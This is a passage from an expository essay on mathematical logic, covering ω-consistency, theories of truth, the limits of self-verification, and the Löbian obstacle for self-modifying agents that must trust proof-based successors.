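4. PA can carry out step 2 itself, and from this it proves that K is equivalent to ¬ω-Con(PA). PA + K therefore has the same theorems as W.

ω-consistency also behaves oddly when beliefs accumulate. Suppose a reasoner starts from W and settles the remaining sentences of arithmetic one at a time. By step 1, it can keep its theory ω-consistent at every stage. But the only complete ω-consistent theory is the set of all true sentences, a result that Salehi credits to Daniel Isaacson, and W has a false axiom. So the reasoner's beliefs, taken all together, are ω-inconsistent. Ordinary consistency cannot be lost in this way, because a contradiction uses only finitely many beliefs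 and would already have appeared at some stage.

### Smoryński's characterisation

A reasoner cannot apply the ω-rule, but it may be able to prove the single sentence "for every x, T proves P(x)". If it trusts T, it can conclude that every number has P. Uniform reflection for T, or RFN(T), expresses this trust. It consists of the sentences "for every x, if T proves P(x), then P(x)", one for each formula P.

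Smoryński's theorem is that T is ω-consistent if and only if T, RFN(T) and the set of all true Π2 statements are jointly consistent. Kolmakov gives a version formalised within arithmetic, where the condition is that T + RFN(T) has no false Σ2 theorems. The two conditions are equivalent because the negation of a false Σ2 statement is a true Π2 statement.

For one half of the proof, suppose T proves every instance P(0), P(1) and so on. Then "for every x, T proves P(x)" is a true Π2 statement. Reflection then gives "every number has P". If T also proves that some number lacks P, there is a contradiction.

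For the other half, suppose that T refutes the conjunction of some reflection sentence and some true Π2 statement. Each instance of the Π2 statement is a true Σ1 statement, so T proves it. T also proves each instance of "if d codes a proof of P(x), then P(x)". If d codes such a proof, T proves P(x), and if it doesn't, T proves that it doesn't. So T proves every instance but also proves that they don't all hold, which makes it ω-inconsistent. *Doubly partially conservative sentences* (2025) uses the same argument to prove a refinement of the theorem.

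The theorem shows how W differs from PA + ¬Con(PA). PA + ¬Con(PA) proves its own inconsistency, so a reasoner who adopts it and then declares that everything it proves is true immediately reaches a contradiction. A reasoner who adopts W can add uniform reflection for W without ever reaching a contradiction, even though W has a false axiom.

### Correct arithmetic about an impossible number

For a theory stated only in the vocabulary of arithmetic, consistency in ω-logic is the same as soundness. The ω-rule yields every true sentence, so any false theorem would lead to a contradiction. A theory with further vocabulary can be consistent in ω-logic but unsound.

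We can extend PA by adding a new constant c and the axioms c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1, c ≠ 2 and so on, much as in the construction of nonstandard numbers. The resulting theory is ω-inconsistent because it proves that c is some number, but also proves, for every number n, that c is not n. All its arithmetical theorems are still true, because a large enough ordinary number can serve as c in any one proof. If c stands for the day a parcel arrives, the theory's arithmetic is correct, but no actual delivery date could satisfy its axioms.

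The implications among the grades are as follows:

```
consistent in ω-logic → arithmetically sound → ... → Σ3-sound
          ↓                                              ↓
     ω-consistent                   →                Σ2-sound → Σ1-sound → consistent
```

None of the implications can be reversed in general. W is ω-consistent but not Σ3-sound, and the theory with the constant c is arithmetically sound but not ω-consistent, so neither ω-consistency nor arithmetical soundness implies the other.

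### Theories of truth

The philosophical debate over whether ω-inconsistency matters has mostly concerned formal theories of truth, which add a predicate "is true" to arithmetic. This predicate lets a reasoner make general claims about its own beliefs, such as "everything I have proved is true".

The obvious principle for a truth predicate is the schema "A is true if and only if A". If the predicate applies to sentences that contain it, the schema leads to a contradiction, because the diagonal lemma gives a liar sentence, which is equivalent to the claim that it is not true. One remedy is to apply the predicate only to sentences of PA. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Axiomatic Theories of Truth* describes a theory of this kind, which proves that everything provable in PA is true. Other logicians keep a single predicate for all sentences and use weaker principles.

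In 1985 Vann McGee showed that some very natural principles already lead to ω-inconsistency. As Stern (2017), in *A Note on McGee's ω-Inconsistency Result*, states the theorem, it applies to any theory that contains Robinson arithmetic and meets four conditions:

1. If the theory proves A, it also proves "A is true".
2. It proves that A and not-A are not both true.
3. It proves that if "A implies B" and A are both true, then B is true.
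4. It proves that if P(0), P(1), P(2) and so on are all true, then "for every x, P(x)" is true.

For any sentence M, consider the series M, "M is true", "'M is true' is true" and so on. Let E be the claim that every sentence in the series is true. By the diagonal lemma, we can choose M so that the theory proves M equivalent to not-E.

Suppose that E holds. Then M is true, since it is the first sentence in the series, and by conditions 1 and 3 not-E is true as well. Each sentence in the series is followed by the claim that it is true, so all of these claims are also true, and by condition 4 E is true. But E and not-E cannot both be true under condition 2, so the theory proves not-E, and hence M. By repeated use of condition 1, it proves that M is true, that "M is true" is true, and so on, but it has also proved that some sentence in the series is not true.

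One use of the ω-rule would turn this ω-inconsistency into a contradiction. Stern shows that with this rule, the predicate "true, and true however often one adds 'is true'" satisfies the derivability conditions, so McGee's result follows from Löb's theorem. The result isn't specific to truth. Fjellstad (2016), in *ω-Inconsistency without Cuts and Nonstandard Models*, identifies McGee's conditions with those of a standard logic of obligation, with "obligatory" in place of "true".

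The best-known theory that meets the conditions is FS, which Harvey Friedman and Michael Sheard introduced in 1987. In Volker Halbach's formulation, it adds to PA the axioms that a negation is true exactly if the negated sentence is not, that a conjunction is true exactly if both parts are, and similarly for the other connectives and the quantifiers. It also has two rules, one for inferring "A is true" from A and one for the reverse. *Development Processes* (2025) counts this symmetry among FS's virtues, and says the theory's main philosophical drawback is that it has only nonstandard models.

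Every arithmetical theorem of FS is nevertheless true. Halbach's proof starts with the ordinary numbers and an arbitrary set of sentences to count as "true", then repeatedly replaces this set with the sentences that hold under the current interpretation. After n revisions, everything that FS can prove with at most n − 1 uses of each rule holds. The revisions never change the numbers, so any arithmetical sentence that holds after them is true.

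### Is correct arithmetic enough?

Some logicians think ω-inconsistent theories of truth are acceptable. Barrio and Da Re, who disagree, quote several of them in *Truth without Standard Models*. Sheard sees no significant obstacle to using such theories. Halbach and Leon Horsten argue that the damage is limited to self-referential sentences about truth, where our intuitions are of little use anyway. Shunsuke Yatabe connects ω-inconsistency with co-induction, a way of defining infinite objects that computer scientists use for processes that never end, and warns that rejecting one means rejecting the other. *In praise of a logic of definitions that tolerates ω‐inconsistency* (2018) argues that any acceptable general logic of definitions must allow some definitions that generate ω-inconsistency.

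Barrio and Da Re object that FS cannot be about the natural numbers, since it isn't true of them under any interpretation of "true". In every model of FS, the truth predicate also applies to nonstandard numbers, which do not code sentences. Barrio and Da Re answer Yatabe with theories that permit co-inductive definitions and still have standard models. Second-order arithmetic, whose quantifiers also range over all sets of numbers, has essentially only one model, the standard one. Barrio and Picollo (2013), in *Notes on ω-Inconsistent Theories of Truth in Second-Order Languages*, show that the second-order version of FS therefore has no model, even though it is consistent and all its arithmetical theorems are true.

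FS also proves that some theorem of FS is not true. It proves that every sentence in McGee's series is a theorem of FS and that some sentence in the series is not true. Yet for each particular theorem, FS proves that this theorem is true. Barrio and Da Re conclude that supporters of FS must regard their own theory as unsound, because they must either accept that some theorem of FS is untrue or deny something that FS proves. Horsten, Leigh, Leitgeb and colleagues (2012), in *Revision Revisited*, call FS "ultimately not very attractive" for the related reason that one cannot naturally add reflection principles to it. The year before, Horsten had viewed FS more favourably, arguing that its correct arithmetic could remove the appearance of unsoundness.

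How much this matters depends on what the theory is for. Someone who uses FS only to derive arithmetical theorems will never derive a false one, and the objection about models gives them no reason to stop. But one reason to want a truth predicate is to endorse everything one has proved, and FS rejects that endorsement. Its correct arithmetic is therefore not enough for a reasoner that has to vouch for its own conclusions.

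| Grade | What a theory at this grade can still get wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | Σ1 claims, such as "this program halts" | PA + ¬Con(PA) |
| Σn-sound | Σ(n+1) claims; it may also be ω-inconsistent | PA + Bn; for n = 1, also IΣ1 + ¬A, whose false axiom is Σ4 |
| ω-consistent | Σ3 claims, such as "some program in this list halts on every input" | PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) |
| Arithmetically sound | claims that use vocabulary from outside arithmetic, even where no interpretation over the ordinary numbers could make them all true | PA with c ≠ 0, c ≠ 1 and so on; FS |
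| Consistent in ω-logic | claims about anything other than numbers | PA with the false axiom "the parcel arrives on day 3" |

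## Why self-examination does not reveal unsoundness

An agent can check how reliable its own theory is by searching its theorems for contradictions, testing its claims case by case, trying to prove that the theory is reliable, or trusting itself and seeing what happens. These checks are internal because they use only the agent's own axioms and reasoning. Some of them can expose an unsound theory, but with certain false axioms, the checks give exactly the same results as they would with true ones.

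### Searching for contradictions

The agent can run a program that lists the theorems of its theory T and stops if it reaches 0 = 1. If the program stops, T is inconsistent and therefore unsound. If T is consistent, the program never stops, and at every stage the agent learns only that it has found no contradiction so far, whether its axioms are true or false. For example, PA and the unsound theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) both pass at every stage.

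Passing the check doesn't even establish consistency, because the shortest proof of a contradiction may be longer than any proof the agent has reached. The agent also can't prove in T that its search for a contradiction will go on forever. Aaronson explains in *What Alan T. did for his PhD* that this would amount to proving that T is consistent.

### Testing an existence claim

If T proves that some number passes a computable test, the agent can test 0, 1, 2 and so on. Finding a number that passes proves the claim, but no finite number of failures can refute it. This is why the ticket buyer's losses did not contradict its theory.

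A deadline would make the test conclusive. Only finitely many programs have a proof in T, of at most n symbols, that they halt. If T is Σ1-sound, all these programs do halt, and the longest of their running times is a deadline for the whole group. The obvious way to calculate this deadline is to run them all until they halt, but if one of them never halts, the calculation never ends. If T is consistent, it cannot prove that the calculation ends for every n. Such a proof would show that a program halts whenever T proves that it does, which implies Con(T), and a consistent T cannot prove Con(T).

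### Proving one's own reliability

By the second incompleteness theorem, no consistent theory that contains PA can prove its own consistency, so the lack of such a proof does not show whether the theory's axioms are true. The textbook *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* adds that such a proof would be no evidence of consistency even if Gödel's theorem did not hold, because an inconsistent theory proves everything.

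To prove its own soundness, the agent would have to prove "if T proves A, then A" for every sentence A. By Löb's theorem, T proves this only for sentences it already proves, so a consistent T cannot prove it for every sentence.

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* finds the same difficulty in the standard logic of belief, where agents believe that they have no contradictory beliefs. Such an agent believes "if I believe a contradiction, then it is true" because it believes the "if" part is false. If the agent can also form beliefs that refer to themselves, Löb's theorem applies to its beliefs, so it believes the contradiction.

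A weaker kind of self-endorsement always succeeds. For each particular number n and sentence A, T proves "if n codes a proof of A, then A". *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits this observation to Gödel, and the proof of Smoryński's theorem also relies on it. An agent can therefore inspect any proof it has written down and endorse the conclusion. But T proves these conditionals whether or not its axioms are true, so an agent that reasons with U can endorse its own proof that PA is inconsistent.

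### Trusting oneself and waiting for trouble

An agent that cannot prove its own reliability might assume it and check whether a contradiction follows. It could add to its theory T the consistency statement Con(T), or the stronger principle of uniform reflection, RFN(T). If T is sound, both additions are true and cannot lead to a contradiction, so finding one would show that T is unsound. But an unsound theory may remain consistent even with these additions.

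An example involves ZFC (Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice), the standard theory of sets, in which mathematicians can formalise most of their work. Let V be the theory PA + ¬Con(ZFC), and assume that ZFC is consistent. V then has a false Σ1 axiom, because a program that searches ZFC for a contradiction runs forever, while V proves that it halts. An agent that reasons with V can nevertheless add RFN(V) without contradiction:

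1. By the second incompleteness theorem, which also holds for ZFC, the theory ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) is consistent. It therefore has a model, M.
2. Some of the objects in M play the part of the natural numbers. Call the collection of these objects N. ZFC proves that the natural numbers satisfy every axiom of PA, so N satisfies them. N also satisfies ¬Con(ZFC), which is a statement about numbers and is true in M. So N is a model of V.
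3. PA cannot define truth for all sentences of arithmetic, but ZFC can, because it can also describe infinite sets of numbers. With this definition, ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) proves that the axioms of V are true and that the rules of inference preserve truth. It follows that every theorem of V is true.
4. That conclusion holds in M, where "true" means true of the objects in N. So all the sentences of RFN(V) are true in N.
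5. N is therefore a model of V + RFN(V), which must be consistent.

The same argument applies to V + RFN(V), since ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) also proves that that theory's axioms are true. The agent can add reflection for the enlarged theory, then for the result, and so on, without ever producing a contradiction, because all the additions are true in N. PA + ¬ω-Con(PA) also remained consistent when reflection was added, but its errors are confined to claims with at least three alternating quantifiers, whereas V is wrong about whether a particular program halts.

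Trusting itself even makes this agent more knowledgeable. V does not prove Con(PA), but V + RFN(V) does, because it proves Con(V), and a contradiction in PA would also be a contradiction in V. Con(PA) is true, and so is every other Π1 claim that the agent gains, because the enlarged theories are consistent. If the agent reviewed its record, it would find a growing list of correct claims that certain programs run forever. The record would also still contain its claim that the search through ZFC will halt, which no observation would have refuted.

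Alan Turing studied repeated additions of this kind in his doctoral thesis. They can continue past the finite stages by combining all those stages into one theory, adding reflection for that theory, and so on. Solomon Feferman proved that each true sentence of arithmetic follows from PA after some such series of additions, as *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) recounts. Con(ZFC) is one of these sentences, so some series of additions would lead from V to a contradiction.

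But the agent has no way to choose the right series. To add reflection for infinitely many stages at once, it needs a program that lists them, and Feferman's theorem depends on choosing these programs carefully. For example, a program might list the stages in order while searching for a contradiction in ZFC, and spoil the list if it finds one. ZFC is consistent, so the list stays in order. But V proves that the program will spoil the list, so an agent that reasons with V will reject the program. To see that the program is safe, the agent would already have to know that ZFC is consistent.

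The agent could also try to test its axioms against a model. Chow (2004), in *Consistent logics with non-well-founded definitions?*, describes a "near-miss" for ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC). This theory proves that a certain set S exists and, for each of its own axioms separately, that the axiom is true in S. The theory proves that ZFC is inconsistent, so it also proves that there is a largest number k for which the first k axioms of ZFC have a suitable model. (The model must have the same natural numbers as the theory itself, so that ¬Con(ZFC) is true in it.) S is a suitable model of those k axioms. For each ordinary number n, ZFC proves that its first n axioms have a suitable model, so k is larger than every ordinary number, and S satisfies every actual axiom of ZFC. An agent that checked its axioms against S one at a time would therefore find them all true, including the false axiom ¬Con(ZFC).

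### A false alarm about consistency

Unlike V, U proves ¬Con(U), so an agent that reasons with U and adds Con(U) reaches a contradiction immediately. The theories differ because each has one false axiom about a search for contradictions in a different theory. U's axiom concerns PA, which is part of U, so a contradiction in PA would also be one in U. V's axiom concerns ZFC, which is much stronger than V, so a contradiction in ZFC need not be one in V.

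The theorem ¬Con(U) is false, because U is consistent. An agent that believed it and searched for the contradiction would search forever. Schwarz's *Suppose ZFC proves its own inconsistency* raises the same issue for ZFC. Chow explains on his website that ZFC could be consistent and still prove that it is inconsistent, because that statement might be true only in nonstandard models.

The alarm still shows that U is unsound. Suppose a theory T proves ¬Con(T). If this theorem is true, T is inconsistent, and if it is false, T has proved a falsehood. T is unsound in both cases. An agent could apply this argument to itself, but the argument would not show it which axiom to give up. The agent could also remove the contradiction by withdrawing its trust and keeping the false axiom.

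### Counting the quantifiers

To measure how hard each grade is to recognise, one can write it out as a statement about numbers and count the quantifiers.

| Property of T | Written out | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | for every d, d does not code a proof of 0 = 1 | Π1 |
| Σ1-soundness | for every d that codes a proof of "some number passes the test", there is a number that passes | Π2 |
| ω-consistency | for every formula P and every proof that some number lacks P, there is an n such that, for every d, d does not code a proof of P(n) | Π3 |
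| Soundness | every theorem of T is true | not expressible in arithmetic |

No other definition could move the first three properties to a lower class. Boolos (1985), in *1-Consistency and the Diamond*, proves this for Σ1-soundness by turning any Π2 question into a question about a theory's soundness. Let A be a Π2 sentence, "for every y there is a z such that H(y, z)", where H is computable. If A is true, all the theorems of PA + A are true. If A is false, there is a number n with no z such that H(n, z), yet PA + A proves that such a z exists, which is a false Σ1 claim. So PA + A is Σ1-sound exactly if A is true, and anyone who could decide which theories are Σ1-sound could decide every Π2 sentence. Similar arguments show that a Π1 sentence A is true exactly if PA + A is consistent, and that a Π3 sentence A is true exactly if PA + A is ω-consistent.

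Full soundness isn't in any of these classes, by a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Suppose that some formula of arithmetic, True(x), held of the codes of exactly the true sentences. The diagonal lemma would then give a sentence L equivalent to "not True(L)", and L would be true exactly if it was not true. Hence there is no such formula. For any sentence A, PA + A is sound exactly if A is true, so a formula that defined soundness would also define truth. Hence no formula defines soundness either. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (2025) points out that stating a theory's global reflection principle, that all its theorems are true, requires an extra truth predicate. An agent that has only the language of arithmetic cannot even state its own soundness in one sentence. ω-consistency, by contrast, is definable in arithmetic, and Salehi suggests that Gödel may have had this difference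 in mind when he called it "much weaker" than soundness.

### Programs that sort theories

The grades therefore differ in what a program can do about them. A program can report every inconsistent theory by searching for contradictions, but it can never certify that a theory is consistent. It can do slightly better if it may revise its answer, by answering "consistent" until it finds a contradiction and "inconsistent" from then on. For every theory, its answer is eventually right and stays right, although nobody can tell when that point has come.

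No program can report exactly the Σ1-unsound theories, or exactly the Σ1-sound ones. Even a program that can revise its answers cannot eventually settle on the right one for every theory. These are standard consequences of a result Boolos proved.

Given any sorting program, one can also construct a theory that it wrongly rejects or wrongly fails to reject. Let C be a program that reads the axioms of a theory and may or may not reject it. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence A that PA proves equivalent to "C rejects PA + A". If C rejects PA + A, then A is a true Σ1 sentence, so PA already proves it. PA + A then has the same theorems as PA, and C has rejected a sound theory. If C doesn't reject PA + A, then A is false, and C has failed to reject an unsound theory.

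The sentence A is contrived, and a program may still sort many theories of practical interest correctly. For instance, a program that knows Con(ZFC) can reject V. But it cannot learn Con(ZFC) by examining V, since V and all the theories the agent builds from it by the additions described above are consistent.

### Self-verifying theories

Some theories do prove their own consistency. Dan Willard began publishing on these "self-justifying" systems in 1993. They avoid Gödel's theorem by being weaker than Robinson arithmetic in one respect. Their basic operations are subtraction and division instead of addition and multiplication, so they can state that x times y equals z but cannot prove that every two numbers have a product. Gödel's diagonal construction relies on that fact, so it fails in these systems. Willard then adds an axiom stating that the system, including this axiom, is consistent,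 and proves from ordinary arithmetic that the resulting system is consistent.

These systems also restrict what counts as a proof. They use semantic tableaux, a method that tries to refute a sentence by breaking it into parts. *How the Law of Excluded Middle Pertains to the Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Willard, 2020) notes that the meaning of "I am consistent" changes fundamentally if a system treats instances of the law of excluded middle, "A or not-A", as axioms rather than theorems. *A Detailed Examination of Methods for Unifying, Simplifying and Extending Several Results* (2011), from the same line of research, calls Gödel's theorem "starkly robust" and says that it sharply limits how strong self-justifying systems can be.

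An agent that reasons in one of Willard's systems gives up a lot for its proof of consistency, since it can no longer prove that a program for multiplying two numbers always finishes. The agent also learns little from the proof, because the theory contains its own consistency as an axiom. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence that means "Peano arithmetic (PA) together with this sentence is consistent". If we add it to PA, the new theory proves its own consistency in one line, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. An agent that checked only whether its axioms included a statement of their own consistency would find one in both cases. The reason to trust Willard's systems is a separate proof, in ordinary arithmetic, that they are consistent.

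Even a correct proof of consistency would leave open whether the theory is sound. The theories with "built-in" consistency that Whittle discusses are an example. If we modify U in this way, it proves that it is consistent in the modified sense. Because U is consistent, the modified theory also keeps all of U's theorems, including the theorem that the search for a contradiction in PA will halt.

### Artemov's argument

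Sergei Artemov keeps all of PA and changes what counts as a proof of consistency. In his proof, a program called the selector produces a separate proof of each instance of Con(PA), and PA proves that the selector always works. Artemov (2024) argues in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* that David Hilbert understood consistency proofs this way, and that mathematicians already rely on the method. For example, mathematicians show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by explaining how, for any given pair, to calculate the product's coefficients and prove the resulting equation.

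The selector for PA starts from a derivation D and finds an upper bound on the number of alternating quantifiers in its formulas. PA can define truth for formulas within that bound. The selector then constructs a proof that every formula in D is true, that 0 = 1 is not, and that D therefore doesn't contain 0 = 1. The definition of truth varies with D, so the separate proofs do not combine into a proof of Con(PA) and do not conflict with Gödel's theorem. *Consistency formula is strictly stronger in PA than PA-consistency* (2025) concludes that Gödel's theorem never settled whether PA can prove its own consistency.

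Gadsby showed that, for any computable property F, the statement "T proves F(n) for every number n" is equivalent to "if T is consistent, then every number has F". If F is the property of not coding a contradiction in T, the second statement becomes "if T is consistent, then T is consistent". This is true of every T, so a selector proof exists for every T, and its existence doesn't show that T is consistent. Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, constructs a selector directly. Given a number n, the selector checks whether n codes a contradiction in T. If n doesn't, the selector turns this calculation into a proof in T that it doesn't. If n does, T proves everything, including that n does not code a contradiction. A weak fragment of arithmetic can prove that this selector works, even if T is inconsistent.

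Artemov knows of selectors like this and rejects them as fakes. He also requires an informal mathematical argument for why a given derivation cannot end in 0 = 1. He says this argument would fail for an inconsistent theory, so the existence of a selector proof is not trivial. He also replies that the usual reading of Gödel's theorem needs a similar informal judgement that Con(PA), and not some contrived formula, expresses consistency. This reply seems fair, and it may be enough to defend the claim about Hilbert's programme.

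Artemov's argument doesn't help to detect a false axiom. He extends it to every theory T that contains PA, and says that its value "depends on how much trust we invest into T itself". For U, the argument is that every line of a derivation D is true, including "PA is inconsistent" if D uses it, so 0 = 1 is not in D. The conclusion is correct, but the argument has a false premise. An agent that reasons with U accepts the premise and will find nothing wrong.

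Artemov also writes that PA can prove reflection for itself in the serial sense, where the instances are sentences of the form "if n codes a proof of A, then A". U proves all of these about itself too. Artemov suggests that his results remove a perceived logical barrier to AI systems that verify themselves, and that PA can serve as a "self-certified verification engine" for Π1 claims. The restriction to Π1 claims matters because consistency guarantees that the Π1 claims a theory proves are true, but the certificate does not cover a claim that a program will eventually halt. An agent with V's false axiom would have the same certificate.

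### The position of human mathematicians

A machine can be built to add Con(T) to its theory T, as a person would. The agent that reasons with V does this, and it is right about its own consistency but wrong about ZFC. This is a reply to J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, who argued that people have an advantage over machines because a person can see that a machine's theory is consistent when the machine cannot prove it. It also addresses a possible objection that these results prove too much, since mathematicians reason from assumptions too and are confident that PA is sound.

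Mathematicians are in the same position with respect to internal checks. A proof in ZFC of 1 = 0 would show that ZFC is inconsistent. Friedman (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, asked the members of a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics what evidence that ZFC is arithmetically unsound would look like. The only evidence Joe Shipman could think of was a proof that ZFC is ω-inconsistent, for example a proof in ZFC of its own inconsistency. Chow (2009), in *Arithmetical soundness of ZFC*, gave the same example. Friedman replied to Shipman that this would require finding a contradiction in ZFC plus the axiom that an inaccessible cardinal (a very large set) exists, a theory that proves Con(ZFC). All of this is the kind of evidence that U provides. If ZFC were unsound in the way that V is, no such evidence would exist.

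Mathematicians can prove that PA is sound by working in a stronger theory, such as ZFC, that can define arithmetical truth. The proof shows that PA's axioms are true and that its rules preserve truth. The proof in ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC) that V is sound has the same form, but its conclusion is false. The two proofs differ in whether the stronger theory's axioms are true, and neither proof establishes that they are. Any advantage mathematicians have over an agent that reasons with V comes from having had better grounds for choosing their axioms, such as an understanding of counting or long experience of calculation. Someone who had learned V's axioms as a child and had only internal checks could be just as confident.

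## Agents that trust their successors

An agent that can rewrite its own program has a practical reason to trust proofs it has not seen. Before it hands control to a successor, it needs to conclude that the successor's decisions will be good without yet knowing what they will be. If the successor acts on proofs, the agent has to infer "this action is good" from "my successor will have proved that this action is good". That inference is an instance of the reflection principle, which a consistent theory cannot prove for itself.

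### The suggester–verifier agent

Fallenstein and Soares, in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, describe an agent that makes one observation and then chooses one action. It has a fallback policy, which gives a default action for each observation, such as doing nothing. A program called the suggester tries to find something better. It may be clever, but nobody has to trust it, because it must supply a formal proof in a theory T with each action it proposes. The proof must establish what Fallenstein and Soares call the target theorem:

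```
expected utility of the proposed action ≥ expected utility of the fallback action
```

A verifier checks the proof line by line. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the fallback action if the proof is faulty or the suggester returns an error. The agent never has to calculate an expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities), since it only needs a definition of the function that can be reasoned about in T.

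If everything T proves is true, this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. T's consistency alone would not guarantee this. The ticket buyer who reasoned in PA + ¬Con(PA) had a valid proof that each purchase was better than doing nothing, and the verifier would have accepted every proof.

An action can include a change to the agent's own program. Suppose the suggester proposes to install a successor of the same design, with its own theory T′, suggester and fallback policy. The agent can prove the target theorem if it can prove three things:

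1. The expected utility of installing the successor is the average of what the successor's actions would achieve, over the observations it might make (with an allowance for the chance that something breaks it first).
2. If the successor always took its own fallback action, the result would be at least as good as the agent's present fallback.
3. Whatever the successor does will be at least as good as the successor's fallback action.

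Fallenstein and Soares assume that T proves the first two, which are claims about the environment and the new fallback policy. To prove the third, the agent reads the successor's code, which shows that after any observation, the successor either takes its fallback action or takes an action that T′ proves to be at least as good. In the latter case, the agent still has to conclude from the proof in T′ that the action is at least as good, so T must prove reflection for T′.

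The agent can't avoid this problem by checking the successor's proofs, because it can endorse a particular proof only once it has that proof, and the successor hasn't produced any yet. The agent could work out in advance what the successor would do after every possible observation, but then it would have little need for a successor. The problem arises even if the agent leaves its own program unchanged, since Fallenstein and Soares treat that as installing an identical successor.

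### The Löbian obstacle

The most natural successor uses the same theory, so T′ is T. T would then have to prove reflection for itself, which it can do only if it is inconsistent. By Löb's theorem, T would prove every claim for which it had reflection, including the claim that every action is at least as good as the successor's fallback. That would make the new fallback policy the worst possible.

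If T is ZFC, which is presumably consistent, it doesn't prove reflection for itself, so the argument stops at the third step. The agent then keeps to its fallback even when the proposed rewrite is obviously safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which announced their paper, explains that a "tiling" agent approves building agents highly similar to itself, so that the design repeats like tiles.

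If a successor is simple enough that the agent can prove directly what it will do, the agent can approve it without a reflection principle. The obstacle arises with successors whose conclusions the agent can't foresee, and these are the ones most worth building.

### The procrastination paradox

It may seem that the agent should simply assume reflection as an extra axiom. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox shows what such an axiom can lead to. There is one agent at each of the times 0, 1, 2 and so on, and each can press a button or leave it for the next. All that matters is that someone presses it at some time, and nobody minds waiting. The paradox needs four premises:

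1. Each agent presses the button unless it finds a proof, in its own theory, that a later agent will press it.
2. Each agent can prove that the next agent follows this rule, and that the next agent's search for a proof will end.
3. Each agent trusts the next, which means it can prove that if the next agent's theory proves that a later agent will press the button, then a later agent will.
4. Each agent searches long enough to find the following argument.

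Suppose the agent at time 5 is deciding whether to press the button. It reasons that the agent at time 6 will either press it or not. If that agent doesn't, it must have proved that someone will press the button later, and since its theory is trustworthy, someone will. The agent at time 5 concludes that someone will press the button after time 5 either way, so it doesn't press it. Every other agent reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button.

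Each agent has proved the false statement "some later agent presses the button". This statement is Σ1, because each agent's search is finite and one could check the agents one at a time. The agents' theories are therefore not even Σ1-sound, although nothing so far shows that they are inconsistent.

The argument lacks a base case. The belief of the agent at time 5 is true if the agent at time 6 presses the button or has a true belief that someone will press it later. That belief in turn depends on the agent at time 7, and so on. Proving by induction that these beliefs are true would require an agent at which the regress stops, and none of the premises provides one. Premise 3 makes this gap easy to miss because it lets each agent treat the next agent's conclusion as established, even though the next agent reached it by trusting its own successor in the same way.

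A last agent would supply the base case. Suppose the sequence ends at time 1,000 and all the agents know this. The agent at time 1,000 has no successor, so if its theory is sound, it cannot prove that someone will press the button later. It therefore presses the button, and the earlier agents were right to wait.

An agent avoids this problem if it and its successor both reason in ZFC. It cannot prove the instance of reflection in premise 3, so it presses the button at time 0. Fallenstein and Soares therefore see the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's solution to the paradox, and they warn that anyone who works around the obstacle must take care not to bring the paradox back.

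### Endless chains of trust

Another idea is to give each agent a different theory. The agent at time n uses a theory Tn, which consists of PA and, for each sentence A, the axiom "if Tn+1 proves A, then A". No theory refers to itself directly. Each theory is defined in terms of the next, so the definition has no starting point, but the diagonal lemma makes it legitimate.

All these theories are inconsistent. To prove this, let I be the statement "every theory in the chain is inconsistent", and suppose that PA proves I. Every Tn contains PA, so it proves that Tn+1 is inconsistent. But Tn also trusts Tn+1 about 0 = 1, so it proves that Tn+1 is consistent. Every Tn is therefore inconsistent, so I is true. PA can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if PA proves I, then I". By Löb's theorem PA proves I, and since PA is sound, I is true.

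Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reaches the same result in a different way. It shows that the definition determines the theories uniquely, up to equivalence. A chain of inconsistent theories satisfies the definition, so the theories it defines must be inconsistent.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff avoided the contradiction by putting a guard on each axiom:

```
Tn = PA + "if n does not code a contradiction in ZFC,
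           then whatever Tn+1 proves is true"
```

The second line stands for one axiom per formula. For any particular n, PA can prove by a finite calculation that n doesn't code a contradiction in ZFC, so each Tn still fully trusts Tn+1. But PA cannot prove that this holds for all n, because that would amount to proving Con(ZFC). It therefore cannot prove in general that each theory in the chain trusts the next, and the argument about I fails.

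If ZFC is consistent, so are the guarded theories. The proof uses a model M of ZFC + ¬Con(ZFC), like the one used earlier for V = PA + ¬Con(ZFC). In M there is a first number, c, that codes a contradiction in ZFC, and c is nonstandard. The guard fails at c, so in M the theory Tc has the same theorems as PA. The theory before it is PA plus reflection for PA, and each earlier theory adds reflection for the one after it, down to T0. M satisfies the axioms of ZFC, which prove by induction that all these theories are true of the natural numbers. So T0, T1, T2 and the rest are true of M's natural numbers.

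Fallenstein's *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent* points out that the guarded theories are nevertheless unsound, because each of them proves that ZFC is inconsistent. Let J be the statement "every theory in the chain proves ¬Con(ZFC)", and suppose that PA proves J. Then Tn proves that Tn+1 proves ¬Con(ZFC), and the rest of the proof in Tn has two cases. If n codes a contradiction in ZFC, then ZFC is inconsistent. If n doesn't, Tn trusts Tn+1, so again ZFC is inconsistent. Hence every Tn proves ¬Con(ZFC), which is J, and Löb's theorem again shows that J is true.

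This is the procrastinators' argument with "n codes a contradiction in ZFC" in place of "the agent at time n presses the button". Each theory implies that its own number or a later one codes a contradiction. Agents using these theories would never contradict themselves, but they would wait forever for someone to press the button. In M the regress ends at c, which is larger than every ordinary number, so in reality that time never comes.

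Albert Visser constructed a similar chain, which *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* reproduces. Each theory in the chain proves uniform reflection for the next. All of the theories are consistent, but none is Σ1-sound.

### Successors with weaker theories

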